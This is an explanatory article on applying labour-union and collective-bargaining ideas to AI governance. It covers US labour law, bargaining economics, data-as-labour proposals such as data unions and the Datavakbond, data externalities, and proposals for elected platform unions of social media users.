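# Labour-Union Analogies for AI Governance: Collective Bargaining with AI Developers on Behalf of Human Interests

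## What does a labour union do, and which parts are being borrowed?

A labour union is an organisation of workers that negotiates with their employer over pay and conditions. Since the late 2010s, a number of legal scholars, economists and campaigners have proposed similar organisations for people affected by artificial intelligence. These would negotiate with AI developers, the companies that train and sell AI models, rather than with the many businesses that use the models. They would use collective bargaining, in which an organisation negotiates with a firm on behalf of many people and reaches one agreement that binds the firm towards all of them.

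The union analogy is appealing because individuals have little leverage over AI developers. A writer who dislikes what a developer does with her books, or a subscriber who dislikes a change to a chatbot, can complain or leave, but the developer loses almost nothing either way. Workers in large factories were once in much the same position, and they got out of it partly by acting together and partly through laws that forced employers to negotiate with them.

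In the United States that law is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Employers of the time fired and blacklisted union members, and the National Archives recounts citywide general strikes, factory takeovers and violent clashes with police in the years before Congress acted. The opening section of the statute, which appears in full in the NLRB's *National Labor Relations Act*, rests the case on "inequality of bargaining power" between individual employees and employers organised as corporations. Congress found that the imbalance held down wages and purchasing power and made depressions worse. (The NLRB is the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections and rules on complaints.)

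### The mandate

The bargaining unit is the group of people whom one union represents in one negotiation. The Board decides case by case whether that unit is everyone at an employer, one plant, one craft, or some smaller subdivision. When a substantial number of employees want a union and the employer declines to recognise it, the Board can order a secret ballot within the unit. Under a rule called exclusive representation, a union that wins a majority then bargains for everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it and those who never join.

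Exclusive representation, the rule that an employer must bargain only with the union most workers chose, is the least intuitive part of collective bargaining and probably the most important. Without it, an employer could offer slightly better terms to anyone who stayed outside the union, and the union would lose its members one by one. An employer also may not sign a contract with a union that only a minority of workers supports, except in construction, according to the NLRB's *Interfering with or dominating a union (Section 8(a)(2))*. An individual worker keeps a narrow right to take a personal grievance to management, provided the outcome does not contradict the contract.

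A union with a monopoly on representation can abuse it, so the law requires the union to represent all employees in the bargaining unit fairly, in good faith and without discrimination. For example, it cannot refuse to pursue an employee's grievance because that person criticised union officials or never joined the union (NLRB, *Right to fair representation*).

Dues fund a union's work. The NLRB's *Union dues* explains that federal law lets a union and an employer agree that everyone in the unit must start paying within 30 days of being hired, although a worker may decline membership and pay only the share that covers representation. The National Right to Work Foundation (2025), a campaign group that opposes compulsory dues, counts 26 states where employees cannot lose their jobs for paying nothing, even though the contract still covers them. Any organisation that benefits payers and non-payers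 alike has trouble collecting dues. A body for millions of users or writers would have this problem from the start, and it would have no payroll from which to deduct the money.

Employers can weaken independent unions by setting up a company union, a representative body that the employer funds or controls. The US National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate a labour organisation, interfere in its running or give it financial support. Its definition of a labour organisation also covers staff committees and representation plans that are not called unions. A developer that paid for a council of its own users would be doing something that US law forbids an employer to do with its employees.

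These rules cover only employees. The Act excludes independent contractors, supervisors, farm labourers and domestic workers, and it gives no rights to people who use a company's product or whose writing was used to make it. A group of users or writers that wanted the same rights would need a new statute, and until then competition law might treat their joint demands as price-fixing.

### The duty to bargain

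Once a union has majority support, the employer has a legal duty to bargain with it in good faith. The two sides must meet at reasonable times and sign any agreement they reach, but under the statute this duty "does not compel either party to agree to a proposal".

The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative (Section 8(d) & 8(a)(5))* lists specific rules that give the duty more force. With a few exceptions, the employer may not change pay, hours or working conditions until the two sides reach an agreement or a genuine deadlock (an "impasse"). It may not bypass the union by dealing directly with employees. It must also give the union information. Judge Chagares, writing for a federal appeals court in a case about the sale of a healthcare network, described this obligation broadly, as a duty to provide all information relevant to bargaining.

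Charlotte Garden's *Platform Unions* (2024), a law-review article on social media, illustrates the difference a union makes with the example of an employer that wants to change its staff health plan. Without a union, the employer announces the change after deciding on it, and few workers have the knowledge or leverage to object. With a union, the employer must first bargain with people who have lawyers and actuaries and who remember how it behaved last time. The two sides may even find a quite different solution to the problem that prompted the change.

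The duty to bargain has two limits that matter to anyone who wants to copy it. First, after a valid impasse the employer may impose terms it had already offered, so the duty gives the union a hearing and some delay but no veto. Second, the employer need not bargain over changes in the scope and direction of its business, only over the effects of those changes on employees. The NLRB warns that it can be hard to tell which decisions are exempt, but decisions about which model to train or when to release it look a good deal like decisions about scope and direction. A faithful copy of US law would therefore probably leave out much of what people worried about AI most want to discuss.

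### The strike

An employer may lawfully keep refusing a union's demands, so the union needs a way to make refusal costly. Its main one is the strike, in which members stop work together. American law protects strikers only partly. Employees who strike for better pay or conditions remain employees and cannot be discharged, but the employer can hire permanent replacements and leave the strikers to wait for vacancies. According to the NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike*, only employees who strike against an unfair labour practice, meaning a breach of the National Labor Relations Act by the employer, are protected from permanent replacement.

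A contract may contain a no-strike clause, and strikers who break it can generally lose their jobs. A union also may not strike to force its members' employer to stop doing business with another firm. For example, staff at a private hospital could not lawfully strike to make it drop an AI supplier over the supplier's conduct elsewhere. Employers can use a lockout, shutting employees out of work to pressure the union.

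Many other countries rely more on sectoral bargaining, which sets terms for a whole industry rather than one firm. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) describes how German unions act at the industry level while works councils represent staff inside each workplace. The councils have strong legal rights but cannot strike, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

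### Why acting together changes the price

The economic reason for all this is that a firm can replace one worker and cannot easily replace all of them at once. A simple bargaining model puts numbers on the point. A party's fallback is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. The surplus is whatever they earn together beyond their two fallbacks. Each side then receives its fallback plus a share of the surplus, so that for the group:

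group's return = group's fallback + share × (joint earnings − firm's fallback − group's fallback)

Suppose a firm earns 100 with the group and 40 without it, and the group could earn 10 elsewhere. The surplus from working together is 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. An equal split gives the group 10 + 25 = 35 and leaves the firm with 65. If the firm then finds a substitute and could earn 85 without the group, the surplus shrinks to 5 and the group gets 12.5, even though its members work as well as before. Under an equal split, each extra point the firm could earn without the group reduces the group's payoff by half a point, until the surplus reaches zero when the firm could earn 90 alone.

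The members would get less if they bargained individually. Suppose the group has ten people, each able to earn 1 elsewhere. If one leaves, the firm hires a stranger for 1 and loses another 1 to recruitment and training, so it clears 98 instead of 100. After subtracting the 1 the person could earn elsewhere, the surplus from keeping them is 100 − 98 − 1 = 1. An equal split gives the person half of that surplus on top of their outside earnings, or 1.5. Ten such bargains total 15, compared with 35 when the ten bargain together.

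Much of labour law can be understood by how it affects each side's fallback if talks stall. The rule on permanent replacements affects the firm's fallback, because a strike gives workers less leverage when the firm can easily hire substitutes. A strike fund improves the workers' fallback by giving members something to live on during the stalemate.

The model is crude. It assumes an equal split, and it applies to a group only if the members stay united. Under the formula, strikes would also never happen, because two parties who knew all the numbers would agree on 35 immediately. Real strikes happen partly because each side misjudges how much the other can endure, which is another reason unions want the employer's information.

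### Countervailing power

*The Essential Galbraith* (2001) reprints a 1952 chapter in which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith turned this observation about workers into a general theory of markets. Economists had long held that rival firms restrain a powerful firm. Galbraith argued that in industries with only a few giants, the restraint came from suppliers or customers who had organised. He used the term "countervailing power" for organised power on one side of a market that offsets concentrated power on the other.

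Steel was Galbraith's leading case. A customer who thought a mill was overcharging could go to another mill or do without steel. A steelworker normally could not move and had to have work, and as late as the early 1920s the industry ran a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour shift every fortnight when the shifts changed. Galbraith argued that the steelworkers' union arose more from the power of the steel companies than from the talent of any organiser. Workers needed protection from that power, and the companies' market power also produced profits that a union could claim a part of. That would explain why American unions were strongest in industries such as cars, steel and rubber and almost absent from farming, where most growers had no such profits. In California, where large farms did have power over their labourers, there were persistent attempts to organise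 them.

The theory is wrong, or at least goes too far, where Galbraith claims that power on one side of a market can generally be relied on to produce power on the other. He later conceded that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme". American workers faced blacklists and police before Congress stepped in. By Schmalz and colleagues' figures, the share of the US workforce in unions fell from 20.9 per cent in 1980 to 11.9 per cent in 2000, with no matching decline in large corporations.

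Galbraith's exceptions are more useful to the AI proposals than his rule. Countervailing power needs some minimum opportunity and capacity to organise. Another group may also already fill the role. American chain stores forced down their suppliers' prices, which left little room for the consumer cooperatives that did the same job in Scandinavia. Buyers also lose bargaining power when demand exceeds supply, because the seller has other customers waiting. An organisation of chatbot users would be in a weak position to bargain with a developer that already had more demand than its computers could serve.

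### Four sources of union power

Sociologists of labour have more precise terms for the kinds of power a union can draw on. Their "power resources" approach grew from work by Erik Olin Wright and Beverly Silver around 2000. *The power resources approach* (Schmalz, 2025) still sorts workers' power into the four categories that Schmalz and colleagues used in 2018.

Structural power comes from people's place in the economy, so they have it even before they organise. Workers on an assembly line can halt the whole plant by stopping one part of it. Workers can leave for another job if they have rare skills or unemployment is low. In the bargaining model, structural power lowers the firm's fallback or raises the workers' fallback.

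Associational power comes from forming an organisation. Membership numbers are the usual measure, but this power also depends on money, competent staff, cohesion and members who are willing to act as well as pay. Schmalz and colleagues hold that associational power can partly make up for a lack of structural power but cannot fully replace it. This limit matters for any plan to sign up very large numbers of people who each supply a developer with very little.

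Institutional power consists of legal rights and settled procedures, such as the duty to bargain. It usually comes from earlier fights, and it lasts, so a union can keep using its legal rights after its membership has shrunk. It also restricts what the union can do, as a no-strike clause does. Societal power, finally, is support from outside the union, gained through alliances with other groups or by winning the public argument about what is fair.

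Two cases from the same literature resemble the AI proposals more closely than a steelworkers' union does, because the workers had no employer. Street vendors in India, who faced confiscations and sudden evictions, formed a national association of unions, community groups and individual members and won changes in policy. Minibus and motorcycle-taxi drivers in Uganda organised through a transport union and made substantial gains. So people can organise successfully without conventional jobs. But the vendors dealt mainly with the state rather than a firm, and drivers can block roads, a form of pressure few software users have.

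The legal part is harder to borrow. In the 2010s the United Auto Workers, with help from the German union IG Metall, tried to bring a German-style works council to Volkswagen's plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The attempt failed, and Schmalz and colleagues conclude that a strategy built for one country's institutions is hard to use in another's. The union did win an ordinary American union election at the plant in 2024.

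### Who would bargain over AI

Writers have proposed union-like bodies for four groups. Proposals for data producers, whose writing, pictures, recordings or clicks are used to train a model, borrow the idea of selling an input jointly and withholding it if necessary. For users, who rely on the finished product, Garden would let those on a social media platform elect a union to bargain over its rules, which borrows the legal framework of unions more than the strike. The staff of AI companies need to borrow the least because most are already employees, but bargaining for the interests of people outside the firm would be new. Proposals for the public as a whole borrow the idea of a mandate to negotiate for everyone affected, and they are the furthest removed from any workplace.

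Garden does not want to import US labour law wholesale, because platforms differ from workplaces and because the law has serious faults of its own. She treats it as a guide to what to ask. Five questions of that kind can be put to every proposal:

- Who belongs? A payroll settles this at a workplace. Nobody keeps an equivalent list of the people whose words went into a training set, and "the public" has no edge at all.
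- What can they withhold? The answer might be labour, data, subscriptions, or nothing much beyond goodwill, and it fixes how far the developer's fallback lies below what it earns with their cooperation.
- Who must negotiate? A developer may talk to a voluntary association as a courtesy and stop whenever it likes. Only law or real pressure turns the courtesy into an obligation.
- Over what? Payment for data is a narrow subject with a number at the end of it. The safety of a new model is a wide one, and it falls close to the decisions that American employers may take alone.
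- Who enforces the result? The NLRB can order an employer to stop breaking its duties. A new body would need some agency or court to do the same, or enough continuing leverage to punish a breach itself.

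## Should data count as labour, sold through a union?

People who post reviews, tag photographs or correct a machine translation produce data that AI developers can train on, but they rarely get paid for it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that companies should pay users for what they contribute. In *Radical Markets* (2018), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed that users should organise to get this payment.

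Posner and Weyl diagnosed monopsony, a market with so few buyers that they can hold the price down. They suspected that Facebook and Google were paying users no wage for their data beyond the value of the free services they got in return. Citing Galbraith on countervailing power, they proposed a union to provide it.

### Putting a union between the user and the platform

The "data labor union" would recruit people by promising them more for their data. Once it was large enough, it would threaten Facebook or Google with a data strike, in which members together withhold their data or stop the use that generates it. In the simple version, members would stay off the site for a day. A more ambitious version would have them reach their Facebook accounts through a platform run by the union. The union would normally pass everything on, but in a dispute it would close or restrict the accounts until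 the firm agreed to pay.

Routing the data this way would enforce a strike automatically, since strikers could not quietly log back in. The firm would lose both data and an audience for its advertisements, because the same people provide both. Posner and Weyl compare this to car workers who could refuse to buy cars as well as to build them. They also expected network effects to help. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and during a strike those friends would be absent and might think badly of anyone who logged in. Between strikes, the union would certify the quality of its members' data and help them develop their skills. It might also share the data among several firms, which would weaken the largest firm's dominance.

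In a short blog post, *Should Facebook users organize a "union"?*, Posner asked whether the scheme was "a new dawn or dystopia", whether it was technically feasible and how it would work in law. He suggested that an enterprising professor of labour law might think about it. One dystopian possibility is that a data union could lock its members out of their own photographs during a strike, a power that ordinary unions lack. The book concedes that data unions might abuse their authority, but judges the risk worth taking while no market for data exists.

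A more practical problem is that Facebook would have to accept log-ins through an organisation designed to cut it off. Posner and Weyl point out that an internet service provider could already organise such a strike, though it would have to set itself up as a labour union to avoid antitrust charges.

Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl, set out the economics behind the proposal in a five-page paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). They contrast two attitudes to data. The first treats it as capital, a by-product of consumption that belongs to whichever firm collects it. Under this view, the returns reward entrepreneurs, and people displaced by AI live on a basic income. The second treats data as labour that belongs to the people who generate it, and paying them encourages more and better data and creates a new kind of job. They admit that the contrast is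 too stark, partly because data also depends on firms tracking, recording and organising what users do.

Their evidence of monopsony comes partly from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Other economists had varied the pay at random and found an elasticity of labour supply well below one, so a buyer who cut pay by 10 per cent would lose much less than 10 per cent of the work. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues estimated an even weaker response among active members of a Microsoft programme that rewards Bing searches with loyalty points. The Mechanical Turk result suggests that buyers can underpay, but the Bing result is harder to interpret because people mostly search when they want to find something, whatever the points are worth.

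Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues thought that a market for data labour would need competition between technology companies and help from governments, as well as unions. Brookings' *Should we treat data as labor?* (2018), the same group's version for general readers, raises the question of how a "minimum data wage" would work when people enjoy the work. Lanier and Weyl both worked for Microsoft, and the group noted in the academic paper that Microsoft might benefit if users saw themselves as producers, because it relied less on free data than Facebook and Google did. This helps to explain why a plan for a union came out of a technology company, though it is not an argument against the plan.

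### The Datavakbond

Paul Tang, a Dutch Labour member of the European Parliament, took the idea of data as labour from *Radical Markets* and promoted the Datavakbond, a data union based in Amsterdam. Data unions pool their members' data and negotiate the terms of its use. According to *Letting Facebook and Google pay for data as labor* (2018), an article in the Dutch online magazine Netkwesties, 50 of the first 1,300 members came to the founding meeting on 29 June 2018. Tang and his co-founder, Reinier Tromp, hoped to attract millions of members.

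The members had not yet settled what to demand. Their early plans were to make people aware that their data had value, offer a toolkit for protecting privacy, and sue companies that broke the European Union's data-protection law. Tang thought the union would not have to be very big before Facebook and Google would talk to it, because the companies had an interest in keeping their users happy.

The Japan Times still listed the Datavakbond among early data unions in November 2019 and said it aimed to negotiate with Facebook and Google. Neither article reports talks with either company, and the union's later history is unclear.

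Tang was probably too hopeful about numbers. Facebook had more than two billion users at the time, so 1,300 members gave the Datavakbond almost no leverage over the company, and nothing in its early plans resembled the gateway that Posner and Weyl had imagined. The television host Arjen Lubach had also just urged the Dutch to leave Facebook, in a campaign that Netkwesties calls a failure. Tang replied that European privacy law protected people only as individuals and that they needed to act together. He described the problem fairly, but the Datavakbond had no way to make Facebook negotiate.

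Netkwesties also reports an objection from Hal Varian, an economist at Google. Varian argued that data is abundant and worth little without the engineers and computing power needed to turn it into AI, which are scarce. Google had an obvious stake in this argument, but Varian is right about any one person's data. His argument is less convincing when applied to everyone's data together, because engineers cannot build much without training data.

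Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues concluded that the returns to data might fall only slowly, or even rise. Extra data adds less and less when the aim is to estimate a single quantity, but machine learning is being applied to harder and harder tasks, and many of these can't be attempted without a large number of examples.

### What would each member receive?

As an invented example, suppose that AI developers together take in 100 billion dollars a year in revenue, and that a data union wins 10 per cent of it and shares the money equally among a billion people. Each person would receive 10 dollars a year. If the union spent 2 dollars per person on keeping records and sending payments, that would use up a fifth of the money. Even if the developers handed over their entire revenue, each person would get 100 dollars a year.

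Advocates have talked about much larger sums. In 2019 Weyl told The Japan Times that estimates ranged from 500 dollars per person a year at the time to 20,000 dollars about 15 years later, when computers would do a third of all jobs on some projections. For a billion people, the lower figure comes to 500 billion dollars a year, five times all the revenue in the example, and the higher one to 20 trillion. Payments that large make sense only if AI takes over a large part of the economy, and Weyl did tie the amount to how much of the economy became automated.

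If the same 10 billion dollars went to only a million people, each would receive 10,000 dollars, enough to matter to a freelance illustrator or a local reporter. They would be unlikely to get that much unless developers badly needed their work in particular. Unions of people with scarce material therefore look more promising than a union of everyone with a Facebook account.

Money is also a narrow measure of what a union could win. A rule against reselling medical records, for example, protects every member fully regardless of how many there are, whereas each member's payment shrinks as membership grows. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, an essay criticising the book, Weyl (2020) regretted that the data chapter had focused on a share of the "digital pie" and neglected who controls the quality of information, where information flows and what holds people's attention. Weyl now thought these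 were often more pressing issues for users to organise around.

### Bargaining by people who produce information

The fullest recent version of the proposal drops the idea that everybody is an unpaid worker and starts from the economics of information. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others negotiate through data intermediaries, trusted bodies that hold or license data for the people who produced it. They cite a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article by Lanier and Weyl for the idea of using intermediaries.

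The argument starts with a problem in pricing information. An investigation or a dataset may cost a great deal to produce, but a second copy costs almost nothing. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of making one more, so information would sell for almost nothing in a fully competitive market. Anyone who wants a return has to restrict copying somehow. Societies have dealt with the problem through copyright, patents, secrecy, public funding for research, and tolerance of some monopolies. Vincent and colleagues think these fixes worked passably until file sharing and social media began to undermine them.

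The difficulty of using information also protected its producers. Somebody had to find the right paper, understand it and work out what follows. AI makes all of that easy. It can also extract the parts of a work that copyright does not cover, such as facts and ideas, and supply them to anyone who asks. This widens the gap between what information is worth to society and what its producers can earn from it.

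If everyone can analyse everything that is public, analysis no longer gives anyone an advantage, and the gains go to whoever has the most money to act on the results. Investors then have reason to pool their capital and let a few decision-makers control it. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which one or a few actors hold most of the financial, informational and market power. Meanwhile, people who see their public work enriching such firms publish less, and developers run short of new material for their models.

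This step is the weakest. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that economists have not settled when large pools of capital outperform small ones, and they give reasons but no data for thinking AI will favour large pools. Cheap analysis might instead help small firms that could never afford analysts. The case for bargaining does not depend on the capital singularity, because a reporter whose readers now get the news from a chatbot has lost income whether or not capital is concentrating.

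At present, information is either private, under one owner's control, or public, where the actors with the most capital can exploit it best. The proposed remedy is a third state, in which trusted representatives would hold the pooled information of many producers and release it cautiously. Their terms could limit what a developer does with the information and require reporting and future payments. Vincent and colleagues also see a safety benefit, because the representatives could test AI systems independently, using material that no system has seen.

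They assign a task to each of six groups:

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Industries and communities that produce information | Form joint ventures that pool data and negotiate licences, and block ways of training on it without a deal |
| Regulators, such as the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice | State that such ventures do not break antitrust law |
| Machine-learning researchers | Improve methods for measuring how much particular data contributes to a model |
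| Designers of software interfaces | Give people clear control over how others use their data |
| AI safety advocates | Put money and advocacy behind collective bargaining |
| Large technology companies and AI labs | Support it, to build trust, reduce harm and keep their customers solvent |

Regulators would permit producers to organise, as labour law does, but nothing in the table resembles an employer's duty to bargain with a union. Developers would negotiate only if they wanted to or could not get the material any other way. The proposal therefore relies heavily on the first row, especially blocking, because a developer that can scrape the same text for free has little reason to buy it.

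One alternative Vincent and colleagues consider is for governments to regulate AI directly. They object that the companies have political influence, that regulation responds slowly and covers too little, and that countries find it hard to coordinate. They also doubt that regulation alone could restore the incentive to produce information that matters to one community or region. Political influence is a problem for their own plan too, since companies that can block a law can presumably lobby against an antitrust exemption. But the plan requires less from the state, because a competition agency can publish guidance without waiting for a legislature.

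The other alternative is to make AI models open, so that no company controls them. Vincent and colleagues reply that this will not spread power if the best closed models stay ahead, or if making money from an open model takes a lot of capital. The second condition matters more because it could hold even if open models caught up.

An economist might object that this scheme is a cartel. It does depend on sellers acting together to keep the price of information above its competitive level, and Vincent and colleagues say openly that they want to create friction in the market. In their one footnote on the danger, they concede that collective action by labour could produce "labor cartel" conditions that are also unhealthy for markets. A plan whose main request to regulators is an exemption from antitrust law needs a fuller answer. A body that controlled most of the good recordings of a rare language,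 for instance, could overcharge a small developer as easily as a large one. Their best answer is a suggestion elsewhere in the paper that intermediaries might license data freely to everyone except the market leaders.

The preprint urged consumers, neighbourhoods and religious communities to pool their information alongside journalists and scientists, and it counted records of people's chatbot use as information to bargain over. In the version that Vincent and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the abstract makes the narrower claim that "small-to-medium sized producers" of information need to be able to appoint representatives to bargain for them. Their companion web page still says that intermediaries can represent anyone who creates valuable data, though it also calls collective bargaining "not a cure-all".

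The narrower claim is easier to defend. A news organisation or a group of illustrators knows what it owns and who its members are, and the sums per member could be worth collecting. Small producers also have a clear bargaining problem. MyData (2025), an organisation that campaigns on personal data, points out that a developer can get similar material elsewhere, or take it without asking at a manageable legal risk, while a publisher that walks away may get nothing. In the bargaining model, the publisher therefore has a much worse fallback than the developer. Pooling helps producers if the developer can then no longer get similar material elsewhere.

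People who pool their data can still earn little from it. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2025), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, the firms that gather data and sell it on, while documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. Vincent and colleagues expect their representatives to care about more than wealth and power, but existing aggregators evidently keep most of the money, so an intermediary would need rules that make it answer to the people whose work it sells.

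### Is there a plan, and is it work?

Levine (2020), in *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and E. Glen Weyl*, a review for the *Journal of Economic Literature*, found most of the book's proposals too poorly thought out to be "a serious plan of action". Levine's general complaint was that the book applies mechanisms built for narrow purposes to problems they do not suit. *David Levine on market design* (2020), a blog post that reprints the end of the review, describes economists who, after designing a system for matching doctors to hospitals, did not assume it would also work for kidney donors and designed a new one from the details up.

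Posner and Weyl had written that the technical details of a data union would be complex but that they could imagine a range of approaches. According to *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2026), a machine-written wiki entry on the Arrieta Ibarra paper, Levine apparently replied with just "If only." He also thought, according to the entry, that the possibility of rising returns to data was too flimsy a basis for so radical a scheme.

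Posner and Weyl have a reasonable reply to Levine's general complaint. Levine mocks them for wanting to replace bargaining with auctions, but a data union would bargain, as unions have long done. Unions did not begin with a finished design either. The narrower complaint is harder to answer, because Posner and Weyl don't make clear how to build the gateway or why Facebook would let it operate. The Datavakbond's start supports Levine, since it had members and a cause but no agreed demands.

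A simpler objection is that scrolling through a website is not work. Most people think of work as something that takes effort and has a claim on their time, and they don't see generating data that way. Advocates can accept this and still appeal to the reasons for labour law, because internet users are in a similar position to workers. Few can avoid handing over data, no single person's data matters much, and firms can find new uses for it years later, much as an employer keeps wide discretion after a worker signs a contract.

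Users are only partly like workers, because leaving a social network mostly means losing some convenience and company, while losing a job can mean losing a home. This weakens the moral case for treating users as workers, but it slightly strengthens users' bargaining position, because a month without an app is easier to bear than a month without wages.

### Data that reveals other people

People who sell their data also reveal facts about others, whereas a worker who accepts low pay mainly harms herself, although she may also lower the pay others can ask for. The economic model in *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this disclosure lowers the price of data. Once other people have given away what a platform wants to know about someone, that person has less reason to protect it and will sell for less. People then sell too much data, and under some conditions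 they would be better off with no data market.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben are siblings, and each would want 10 dollars to reveal their genetic risks. A company that has one sibling's DNA can infer nine-tenths of what it wants to know about the other. If Ann expects Ben to sell, she has only 1 dollar's worth of privacy left to protect, so she will accept any offer above 1 dollar. Ben reasons the same way. The company can therefore buy both samples for little more than 2 dollars, although the siblings lose privacy worth 20 dollars in total. If the samples are worth 12 dollars to the company, the three are 8 dollars worse off overall.

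Acemoglu and colleagues find that the price of data stays too low even when platforms compete, and that competition may make people worse off still. This counts against Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues' view that competition is the first and most natural check on the platforms.

A union that spoke for both siblings would do better. It would count the whole 20 dollars of lost privacy and refuse to sell for less, so a company that valued the samples at 12 would not get them. If the company valued them at 30, the surplus would be 10, and an equal split would put the price at 25. The externality is therefore a good argument for selling data collectively or not at all, even though it looks like an objection to selling it. Acemoglu and colleagues propose sharing data through a mediator, which would stand between people and the platform as a union would.

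But the union has to include both Ann and Ben. If Ann joins and Ben does not, Ben sells his data, and the union can bargain only over 1 dollar's worth of Ann's privacy. Exclusive representation prevents this at an American workplace, but a voluntary data union has no such rule, and the people whose data reveals information about its members may be cousins, neighbours or strangers with similar habits.

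The effect is strongest for personal data. A novelist doesn't need to keep her published novels secret, but other people's novels make hers less necessary to a developer. This improves the developer's alternative to a deal without changing hers. A union of novelists has a simpler task than a union of patients, because it needs only enough good novels, whereas a union of patients needs everyone who resembles a member.

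Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, extends the point about other people. Companies collect data mainly to learn how groups of people behave, so they can apply what they learn to anyone with the same features, including people who never gave them any data. Viljoen therefore argues that paying individuals for data, whether as property or as labour, misses most of what is at stake. Someone who tagged friends in photographs in 2009 could not have known that the pictures would be used for police face recognition ten years later. Payment would encourage people to share even more, and those who most need the money would feel the most pressure to do so.

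Viljoen also doubts that users would organise. The buyers of data are few and well informed, while the sellers are scattered and do not think of themselves as a group. Firms design data collection to be painless, so it provokes little of the anger that brought workers together. This is a strong objection to a union of all internet users, but a weaker one to a union of journalists or illustrators, who already share a trade and often have a professional body. Viljoen is less critical than some of the cost of running a vast system of tiny payments, noting that online advertising already handles billions of instant transactions.

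Weyl gave the best reply on the main point by accepting it. The book's data chapter opened with one person being paid to share a fact that mostly concerned other people, a choice Weyl later called ludicrous. Most data is social, so individuals cannot meaningfully own it, and Weyl came to see this as perhaps the strongest case for data unions. On this view, a union's main purpose is to make decisions that no individual could properly make alone, and getting a better price is secondary.

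This answers Viljoen only for people inside the union. Phenomenal World's *Data as Property?* (2020), an essay that makes much the same case as Viljoen's article, describes how US immigration authorities bought location data that weather and game apps had collected, and used it to find and arrest people they suspected of being in the country illegally. A union of app users might have got its members a good price for that data. It might also have refused to sell, but it would have been acting for people who had no vote in it. The essay argues for public control instead, citing a Barcelona trust that gives residents a say over what data the city collects and why, and the strict limits on how the US Census uses its data. It allows that data could still count as labour under such an arrangement, provided the governance is democratic.

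## Could users elect a union to bargain over a company's rules?

Garden proposes a platform union, which the users of a social media platform would elect to bargain over what the company does with their data and which posts it removes or promotes. It is the most detailed proposal for a union of people who are not workers. Garden's case does not depend on treating data as labour, because users may want a say in a company's rules whether or not their clicks count as work.

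Such a union would need a new law, and Garden says the idea is not politically feasible today. She thinks a bill that could get past Congress and the current Supreme Court would be too weak to be worth having, and companies would object that the law would violate their freedom of speech. She sets these obstacles aside to ask whether the scheme would be useful if it existed.

### Why users might want one

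Garden gives four reasons. The first is the usual argument for labour unions, applied to users instead of workers. Almost no single user matters to a platform, but together users are worth an enormous amount to it.

Her second reason is that most users don't know what a platform is doing, while the company running it knows a great deal about them. A union could study the platform's practices, explain them to members, find out what members want and check that the company keeps its agreements. Regulators do some of this, but they usually have to consider the companies' interests as well.

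Users already act together. Campaigns by breastfeeding mothers led Facebook to change how it treated their photographs. After YouTube wrongly cut off advertising income from many videos, a popular German creator started a Facebook group that 15,000 creators and viewers joined within six weeks. The group and the union IG Metall demanded clear explanations of moderation decisions, a human to discuss them with and an independent board to settle disputes. YouTube talked to some large creators individually but refused to deal with the group. The campaign seems to have influenced YouTube's policies, though it never won an agreement.

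Some Facebook users post notices full of irrelevant legal citations to try to stop the company publishing their private posts. Garden takes even this as a sign that people want influence over platforms and expect to do better by acting together. But it is weak evidence that users would support a union, because copying out a notice takes only a few seconds.

The last reason is that a platform union might help democracy. Members of labour unions vote more than other people and get practice in building coalitions and arguing for a cause. Garden hopes a platform union would have similar effects. But she concedes that labour unions help democracy partly by representing working- and middle-class people and reducing income inequality, which a union of Facebook users might not do.

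### Electing the union

An American workplace has no union until a majority votes for one. Garden would reverse this default for platforms, so that users had representation from the start. Preferably, the ballot would ask only which union they wanted, with no option to have none. Defenders of the non-union default say it lets workers speak for themselves, an argument Garden finds "ludicrous" for platforms, where no ordinary user negotiates anything. Her rule would also give companies less reason to fight elections, since no result would leave users unrepresented.

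She leaves open whether there should be one union or several. Under exclusive representation, users would elect a single union every few years, and the company could not favour a rival union that asked for less. In a plural system, each user would name a preferred union, and the unions would either sign separate contracts or share the bargaining according to their support, as Italian unions do. Users who disagree would then all be represented, but the company could play the unions off against each other. A mixed system could have one agreement for rules that must be the same for everyone and separate contracts for the rest.

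Garden also describes a compromise that the labour-law scholars Sharon Block and Benjamin Sachs designed for workplaces in a project called Clean Slate for Worker Power. It gives a union more rights as its support grows. Facebook had 196 million daily users in the United States and Canada in 2022, so the thresholds would work out as follows:

| Share of users who support the union | What the union may do | Supporters needed at Facebook |
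|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Meet the company and be consulted | No fixed number |
| From 25% | Bargain a contract for its own members | 49 million |
| Above 50% | Bargain for everyone as exclusive representative | More than 98 million |

The American Postal Workers Union represents about 200,000 people. A platform union would need almost 250 times as many supporters just to reach the middle row, so a union that had to recruit users individually would probably never get beyond consultation. Garden's default avoids this problem because a union could take office with a majority of the votes cast, however few people voted.

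To gain bargaining rights, a union would have to run itself democratically, treat all users fairly and stay free of the company's control. The law might also require some expertise. Garden bases this on a Seattle ordinance on ride-hail drivers, which never took effect but would have let only non-profit organisations with experience of negotiating agreements represent the drivers. She also wants the national union to have local groups and groups based on shared interests, where members can take part.

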